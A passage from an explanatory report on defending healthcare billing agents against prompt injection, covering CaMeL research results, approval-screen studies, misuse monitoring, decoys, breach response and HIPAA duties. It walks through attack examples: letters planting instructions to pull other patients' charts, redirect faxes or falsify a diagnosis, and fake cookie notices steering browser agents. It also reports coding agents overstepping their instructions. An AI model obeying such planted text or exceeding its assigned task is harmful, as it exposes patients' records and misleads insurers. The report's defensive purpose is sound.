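4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values and their labels against the clinic's rules.

If the letter contains a request for twelve other patients' notes, the model reading the letter may try to comply, but it can only return a wrong answer because the program has no step that opens another chart.

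A wrong answer can still do harm. For example, if the program takes a fax number from the letter, the attacker can supply their own. The labels in step 4 help because a rule can block the program from sending records to any number that came from an outside document.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a version of AgentDojo where a main agent hands work to specialized helpers. They found a larger drop in performance on ordinary tasks, but CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but Claude Fable 5 started at only 1.5%, and no attack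 succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The study used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any results. If a result showed that the task needed an extra step, the program couldn't add one.

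Prior authorization often needs extra steps, such as answering an insurer's request for an older injury record. The planning model can't safely read that request because it comes from outside the clinic. One solution would be to write plans for common follow-up requests in advance, let the reading model choose only among them, and send anything unusual to an employee.

The protection can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Suppose one agent reads Ms. Rowe's records and sends a summary to a second agent that files requests. The second agent treats the summary as its instructions, so any hostile line left in the summary reaches that agent's planning model. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the Peters-Gill study worked this way. The researchers' fix sends outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read. No attacks succeeded with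 the fix in place, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Plans for agents that click

CaMeL works best with tools that have clear names and fixed inputs. A portal agent instead clicks through pages, and its planning model must plan for pop-ups, slow pages and failed clicks without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to this kind of work. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

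The design reportedly retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure comes from 109 tasks, evidently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected version solved 62 of them given five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure matters more to a clinic, which can't file the same request five times and keep the best result. Newer planning models would probably do better, because the planner's quality affected success the most.

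Text on a page can't add a step to such a plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried two kinds of cross-checks, and neither reliably stopped these attacks. An insurer's portal has fewer places for strangers to put content than a site with advertisements. But if the plan includes a branch for attaching more records when the insurer asks, a forged request could trigger it.

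Policy checks for such an agent would have to apply to the web requests that its clicks produce, as in ceLLMate.

### Checking the plan and taking tools away

A complete plan has another advantage, which is that software can examine it before any step runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert a CaMeL plan into a map of every path it could take and use a standard verification program to test rules on all of them. A clinic could use this rule, for example:

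A[¬submit U approved]

The rule is that, on every path, the agent submits nothing until an employee has approved the request. If a path breaks the rule, the verification program returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The method may reject some safe plans because it assumes loops can run any number of times.

A simpler measure is to permanently remove the tools an attacker could misuse before the agent first reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an attack then can't reveal more than the plan itself does, provided the plan is fixed in advance and each planted instruction triggers only one action. For example, Ms. Rowe's agent could collect her notes from the chart, lose access to the chart search, and then open the therapist's letter. The proof doesn't cover agents that choose each step as they go, as most browser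 agents do.

### Attacks that stay within the task

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) reports the closest medical test of these ideas. The test used invented patient records and an application that writes reports on hospital visits, including some for Covid-19. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application assembled the agent's instructions from data that a user could alter. The redesign divided the work among several agents, gave each one a list of permitted tools, assembled instructions on the server, and screened incoming requests for phrases typical of prompt injection.

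Kearns tested both designs with five small, inexpensive models, generating 800 reports to measure accuracy and running 500 attacks. The table covers the attacks that apply to both designs. Its last two rows show the attacks from the first two rows, grouped by goal.

| Attacks | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Hostile text in the visit record | 42% | 25% |
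| Goal: leak data, misuse tools or replace the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Goal: change the reported diagnosis | 58.8% | 40.0% |

No attack on the redesign disclosed a patient's record, and the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. But the study provides little evidence of how much each control contributed. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked against the original. In six of these, the model tried to use a forbidden tool and the list blocked it. The phrase screening stopped at most six more, and the logs don't show what stopped the other 31. The study didn't test human approval or a network allowlist.

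Kearns scored all the attacks alone, knowing which design each result came from, and ran each attack only once per model and design. The attacks were grouped by goal after the results were known. Kearns also works for a partner of the company whose software platform the application uses.

The results are still a useful warning. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Two of these imitated a physician's note giving a specific probability of Covid-19, and they succeeded against every model in both designs. Because the agent's job was to report a diagnosis, it could report a false one without using a forbidden tool.

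A planted line in Ms. Rowe's letter could similarly tell the agent to write that she has had no physical therapy, which might lead the insurer to deny her MRI. That request would pass all four rules. Kearns proposes having ordinary software copy important values from trusted sources into the report after the model finishes, but didn't test this. A clinic could copy diagnosis codes and visit dates from its health record this way. It couldn't do this for facts that appear only in the therapist's letter, so someone has to compare the answers with the letter.

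### Separating preparation from submission

Skyvern's advice to stop at the review page works better if the agent can't ignore it. The clinic can give the agent permission to prepare a request but not to submit it. An employee reviews the finished request, and a separate program submits exactly that version. If any answer or attachment changes after approval, the program asks for a new review. If the portal doesn't offer a login that can prepare requests but not submit them, the clinic's browser software has to block the submission until an employee approves it.

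The employee also needs enough information to spot a bad request. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 proposed actions from an agent. Half of the actions were unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different approval screens:

| What the screen included | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
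| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganizing it is uncertain, because the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media. Trained billing staff might do better, but they would rarely see an attack, so they might pay less attention.

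For Ms. Rowe's request, a good screen would show the doctor's order, the insurer's portal and the patient's name for each attachment. Above the approval button, it might display a notice that 12 of the 15 files come from other patients' charts. The software should generate this notice from its own records, not from the agent's explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

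### Approval by habit

People approve nearly everything agents ask to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts from the company's coding agent at 97%, up from 93% earlier.

The same article describes an experiment that is better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

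Anthropic had an interest in people doing badly, because it was promoting an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a hospital employee would. But the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command without explaining its effect.

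A clinic can reduce the problem by asking for one decision per authorization request instead of one per click. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan, but they were at least reading the plans. If each review took 33 seconds, as it did for the best group in the Hossain study, checking 40 requests a week for each physician would take 22 minutes. Long medical files would take more time, but the total should still be far below the 13 hours a week that physicians and their staff now spend.

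Some actions shouldn't go to a reviewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. One group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions outside its assigned task, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. The group's rate of blocking such actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had no rules and were asked to approve every step.

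A clinic that sets the rule for bank changes to "ask" relies on an employee to notice one bad prompt among many good ones. An authorization agent never needs to change bank details, so the rule should be "never". An employee who needs to change them can log in separately.

An automatic reviewer model could also help staff decide which requests need a closer look. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer such a reviewer as the only alternative to asking the user, who may have little control over it. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so it isn't directly exposed to hostile instructions in a letter. In an early test on 52 real cases where a coding agent had overstepped its instructions, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people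 check high-stakes changes themselves.

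## Detecting misuse, cancelling access and reporting a breach

Reviewers and policy checks will miss some harmful actions, so a clinic also needs a way to find them afterwards. Security monitoring often looks for accounts that log in at odd hours, connect from unfamiliar computers or open unusually many records. A billing agent may do all of this on a normal night, working at 3 a.m. from a vendor's servers and opening hundreds of charts. A hijacked agent does the same with the same valid login, so these signs may not distinguish it from one working normally.

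### Connecting each lookup to a case

The clinic should count how many patients' charts the agent opens per case as well as per night. Suppose the agent handles 200 cases a night and opens one patient's chart for each. If the therapist's letter leads it to open 12 more charts while working on Ms. Rowe's MRI, the night's total rises from 200 to 212, which nobody would notice, but the count for her case rises from 1 to 13.

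To do this, the clinic has to combine records from several systems:

| Time | Account | Chart opened | Assigned case | Last outside document read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | Agent 7 | Ms. Rowe | Ms. Rowe's MRI | None |
| 2:16 a.m. | Agent 7 | Mr. Hall | Ms. Rowe's MRI | Therapist's letter |
| 2:17 a.m. | Agent 7 | Mrs. Ortiz | Ms. Rowe's MRI | Therapist's letter |

The health record system's log usually contains the first three columns, and nothing in them looks wrong. The clinic gets the case from the work queue and the document from the agent's own transcript. It can also use the last column to identify which letter to examine.

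The account column helps only if the agent has its own account. The Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022), a US policy document, explains that a unique identifier lets an organization link a user to actions "taken by or on behalf of that user".

Silna saves each session's uploads and downloads as well as its video. Prasad and Campbell also describe automatic checks for agents that get stuck in loops, report seeing buttons that aren't in the screenshot, or act against their own stated reasoning. Silna scores each session on how directly the agent reached its goal, and a low score triggers human review. These checks are meant to find failed submissions, though they could also catch some hijackings. An agent that follows a planted instruction efficiently might score well. Silna also checks that a downloaded confirmation names the right patient and procedure, but a request with twelve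 extra notes attached could pass.

### Signals that deserve an alert

| Signal | What it may mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a chart that doesn't match its case | A hijacked agent is collecting records | Two patients have the same name |
| The agent tries to reach a blocked website | Planted text is directing it there | The insurer moved a page |
| A login code arrives when no agent is logging in | Someone else has the password | An employee is logging in |
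| The portal records a login that no agent had leased | Someone stole a password | An employee used the login |
| Bank details, contact details or portal users change | An attacker is redirecting payments or preparing to return | The clinic made the change |

Unexpected login codes are an especially useful signal because they arrive in the clinic's own inbox, where the clinic can see them without the insurer's help. If the account uses an authenticator app instead, the portal sends no message, so the clinic needs the portal's login history to find unexpected logins. The insurer may not provide that history routinely.

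Blocked connections can give an early warning. Maiti's design logs every attempt to reach a destination outside the agent's allowlist. If a hijacked agent first tries an attacker's website, the clinic has a chance to stop it before it tries the insurer's message form.

Software should pause the agent without waiting for an employee when the signs of misuse are clearest, because holding one MRI request until morning usually does little harm. In July guidance on using agents for cyber defense, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly suggests live monitoring, alerts for unauthorized behavior and a way to halt the agent.

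### Decoy passwords and decoy patients

A decoy is a false password or record that no legitimate task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. The clinic could include a fake login in the agent's saved notes, using a website the clinic controls. If anyone tries that login, either the agent is misbehaving or someone has copied its notes. A fake login for a real insurer's portal would be less useful, because the insurer might not tell the clinic about the failed attempt.

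Decoys can also catch an agent that nobody has attacked. A decoy token in the files that the PocketOS agent searched might have raised an alarm if the agent had tried it before finding the real one.

A decoy patient is an invented person in the health record system who has no appointments and never appears in the work queue. Suppose a practice has 10,000 records, ten of them decoys. If an agent opens n records at random, each decoy escapes with probability 1 − n/10,000, so the chance of opening at least one is roughly

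1 − (1 − n/10,000)^10

The chance that a theft includes at least one decoy patient is about 1% for twelve records, 22% for 240 and 65% for 1,000. Decoys are much better at detecting bulk theft than a small leak like the one in Ms. Rowe's case. Attackers don't choose records at random, so the clinic can raise that chance by giving decoys common diagnoses and names near the start of the alphabet.

The clinic has to keep decoy patient records out of real billing, since a claim for an invented patient would be false. It also has to exclude backups and routine reports from the alert for decoy access, because they read every record.

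### The first day after a suspected leak

Suppose an alert at 9 a.m. shows that Ms. Rowe's agent opened the twelve charts overnight. The clinic doesn't know yet whether an attacker also has its passwords, so it should assume so and work through these steps:

1. Cancel the agent's task in the work queue, then stop the agent. In a system like Silna's, where any available machine can pick up saved work, an employee who only shuts down one machine may find that another has resumed the task.
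2. Turn off automatic deletion and copy the letter, the transcript, the agent's saved notes, the session video and the logs. A second employee should do this so that it doesn't delay the next steps.
3. End the agent's sessions, cancel its tokens and remove its client keys from every system that accepts them.
4. Secure the inbox that receives login codes. An attacker who can read it may be able to reset each portal password as soon as the clinic changes it.
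5. Change the passwords, code secrets and security answers, using a computer the agent never controlled. Start with the clearinghouse and health record accounts, which usually open the most records.
6. At every portal, compare the users, contact details and bank details with a saved copy, because an attacker's changes can outlast the cancelled login. If a payment has gone to the wrong account, call the bank and the FBI immediately.
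7. List every patient whose records the agent opened, and find any other agent that read the same letter or a note based on it.

The clinic can start a new agent after it has removed the hostile text and replaced the credentials. If it starts one sooner, the new agent may read the same letter.

### Why dozens of portals slow this down

Steps 5 and 6 take the longest. Prasad and Campbell describe working with dozens of insurers, and one of them, United, has three portals for different types of plan. Each portal has its own way to change a password or enroll a new code secret. Some may not let the clinic end every open session, in which case it would have to call the insurer.

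The company in the earlier example, with 40 clinics and a dozen insurers, has 480 portal logins. If each takes ten minutes to change and check, the whole job would take 80 hours, or two and a half working days for four employees. With a pool of three logins for each pairing of clinic and insurer, it would take 240 hours.

A company can prepare by keeping a list of every login, with what it can do, how to cancel it and whom to call at the insurer. Staff can then start by cancelling the logins for the portals the hijacked agent used that night and any logins that can edit bank details.

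It would be better if the company could close an agent's accounts everywhere at once. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists a standard called SCIM that could do this. SCIM lets software create, update and remove accounts across separate systems, but each insurer would have to support it.

### How long stolen access lasts

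A stolen credential works until it expires or someone cancels it, so its lifetime often depends on how quickly the owner notices the theft. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days, and the criminals who broke into Change Healthcare were in its systems for nine days before they released the ransomware. The forgotten invitation in Ontario, which nobody stole, stayed open for 15 months.

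These cases don't give an average for payer portals, where a stolen password could easily outlast all of them if nobody detects the theft.

### What HIPAA requires before a leak

HIPAA's security requirements don't mention AI agents but already apply to them. The requirements bind providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their business associates, which are contractors that handle protected health information for them. A company that runs billing agents for a clinic is normally a business associate.

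*Technical safeguards*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the main duties. Systems may give access only to people and software programs with approved rights. Each organization must assign every user a unique name or number, verify that users are who they claim to be, and record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. A clinic that keeps logs but never reads them meets only part of that last requirement. Sharing an employee's login with an agent is also hard to reconcile with unique identification.

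HIPAA's privacy rules separately require reasonable efforts to limit most uses and disclosures to the minimum necessary for their purpose. Disclosures to another provider for treatment are exempt, but prior authorization generally counts as payment. A clinic therefore shouldn't let its agent attach Ms. Rowe's whole chart to a knee MRI request just because it's easier than choosing the relevant notes.

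An update to the privacy rules, published in November, will take effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a December report to Congress. Organizations then have another 180 days to comply, with a longer transition for some contractors' agreements, as Pennic reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). The update mainly concerns patients' access to their records and the sharing of data to coordinate care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has separately proposed changes to the security requirements but hasn't adopted them.

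### The stalled Security Rule changes

HHS proposed an extensive revision of the HIPAA Security Rule on January 6, 2025. It has since moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule still applies.

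The proposal might not clarify much for agents anyway. It would require unique passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", but the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal doesn't name any such source.

### Deciding whether a leak is a reportable breach

The reporting rules are in the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. They presume that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach unless the organization can show a low probability that someone compromised the data. It must consider at least four factors, which could come out very differently depending on where the agent sent the twelve patients' notes:

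| Factor | Notes attached to Ms. Rowe's request | Notes faxed to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What data was involved | Names and clinical details | Names and clinical details |
| Who received it | An insurer that must follow HIPAA | An unknown criminal |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The insurer may be able to check | Almost certainly |
| How far the clinic reduced the risk | The insurer may confirm deletion | The clinic can't get the notes back |

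The clinic might be able to show a low probability in the first case if the insurer deleted the notes before anyone read them, but it has little chance of doing so in the second.

An exception covers unintentional access in good faith by a staff member or someone acting under the organization's authority, if the access stays within that authority and leads to no further improper disclosure. A clinic would struggle to apply this exception to a hijacked agent, because the rule doesn't address whether software can act in good faith, and the agent in both examples disclosed the notes to someone else.

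Encrypting the database probably won't remove the duty to report a breach either. That duty applies to information that unauthorized people can read, and the agent sends out readable copies.

An attack on payments may fall outside these rules. If an agent changes only the clinic's bank details, the clinic may lose money without exposing any patient's data. The clinic would still have to check whether the attacker opened patient records while logged in.

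### Deadlines and thresholds

| Who must notify whom | When it applies | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies affected patients | Every breach | No more than 60 calendar days after discovery |
| The provider notifies HHS | 500 or more people | At the same time as the patients |
| The provider notifies HHS | Fewer than 500 people | Within 60 days after the end of the calendar year |
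| The provider notifies prominent local media | More than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction | No more than 60 calendar days after discovery |
| The contractor notifies the provider | Every breach at the contractor | No more than 60 calendar days after discovery |

Notices to patients, the media and the provider must go out "without unreasonable delay" and within 60 days at most, so a clinic that has its facts after a week shouldn't wait for day 60. State laws may set shorter deadlines. Police can also ask for a delay if a notice would impede an investigation, but a spoken request lasts no more than 30 days unless they put it in writing.

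The time allowed for reporting a breach starts on the first day the organization knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A clinic that ignores a clear alert in March may therefore be unable to argue that it discovered the breach in June.

Using a contractor can add a second waiting period before patients learn of a breach. Suppose an AI agent vendor discovers a breach on March 1 and tells the clinic on April 30, the last permitted day. The clinic then usually has until June 29 to tell its patients, 120 days after the vendor found out. If the vendor is the clinic's agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acts on the clinic's behalf, its knowledge counts as the clinic's, and the clinic must tell patients by April 30. A clinic can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring its vendor to report breaches within a day or two.

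Good logs can greatly reduce the number of notices. The provider must notify everyone whose data it reasonably believes was accessed, and it has the burden of proving that it sent all the required notices or that no breach occurred. In the earlier example of a billing company using one login for eight practices, a complete log might show that a hijacked agent opened only 240 records. Without that log, the practices might have to notify all 80,000 patients, HHS and the local media.

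### Official guidance on agent identity

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partners from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released the most direct government advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends strong identity management and continuous monitoring, and advises against giving agents broad access to sensitive data. GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the guidance also advises giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates.

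The agencies go further, advising that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks," according to a privacy forum's discussion of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Prior authorization almost always involves sensitive medical data, so a hospital that followed this advice literally wouldn't use these agents at all. The advice isn't binding, and hospitals are evidently deploying them anyway.

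NIST is still working out what to recommend. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how to keep a log of an agent's actions that nobody can alter, revoke the agent's keys and limit the damage after a prompt injection. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received over 600 formal responses.

The planned project may not help much with payer portals. Its suggested uses are office work, security and software development, and it would initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A clinic's agent is external to the insurer. Maiti wrote in March that no published regulatory guidance covered the security of autonomous agents in healthcare. The May guidance applies to autonomous agents, but it isn't specific to healthcare.

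### Whether the portal's terms allow an agent

For now, whether a clinic may use an agent on an insurer's portal depends mainly on the insurer's terms of use. Terms vary, but those for business websites commonly assign each login to one named person, forbid sharing it and restrict automated access. A clinic needs to check each of these points with every insurer, because permission to use software doesn't necessarily allow several agents to share a login.

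Insurers have good reason to forbid shared logins, because HIPAA requires them to identify their users and examine their activity, and shared logins make both harder.

Prasad and Campbell write that a scheduling system let Silna start large batches of work without overwhelming its own infrastructure or "flagging suspicious activity on the portals". They don't say whether the insurers had agreed to automated logins. If an insurer hasn't agreed, its security staff could reasonably mistake an agent for an intruder.

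Whether breaking the terms is also a HIPAA breach depends on what happened to patient data. Either way, the insurer might suspend the login or the clinic's whole portal account, and staff would have to go back to fax and phone while patients waited. After a leak, the insurer might also try to recover its costs from the clinic.

The safest arrangement is written permission and a separate account that the insurer knows belongs to software. The insurer can then watch that account for unusual activity, and the clinic can more easily ask for login records and an immediate end to all sessions.
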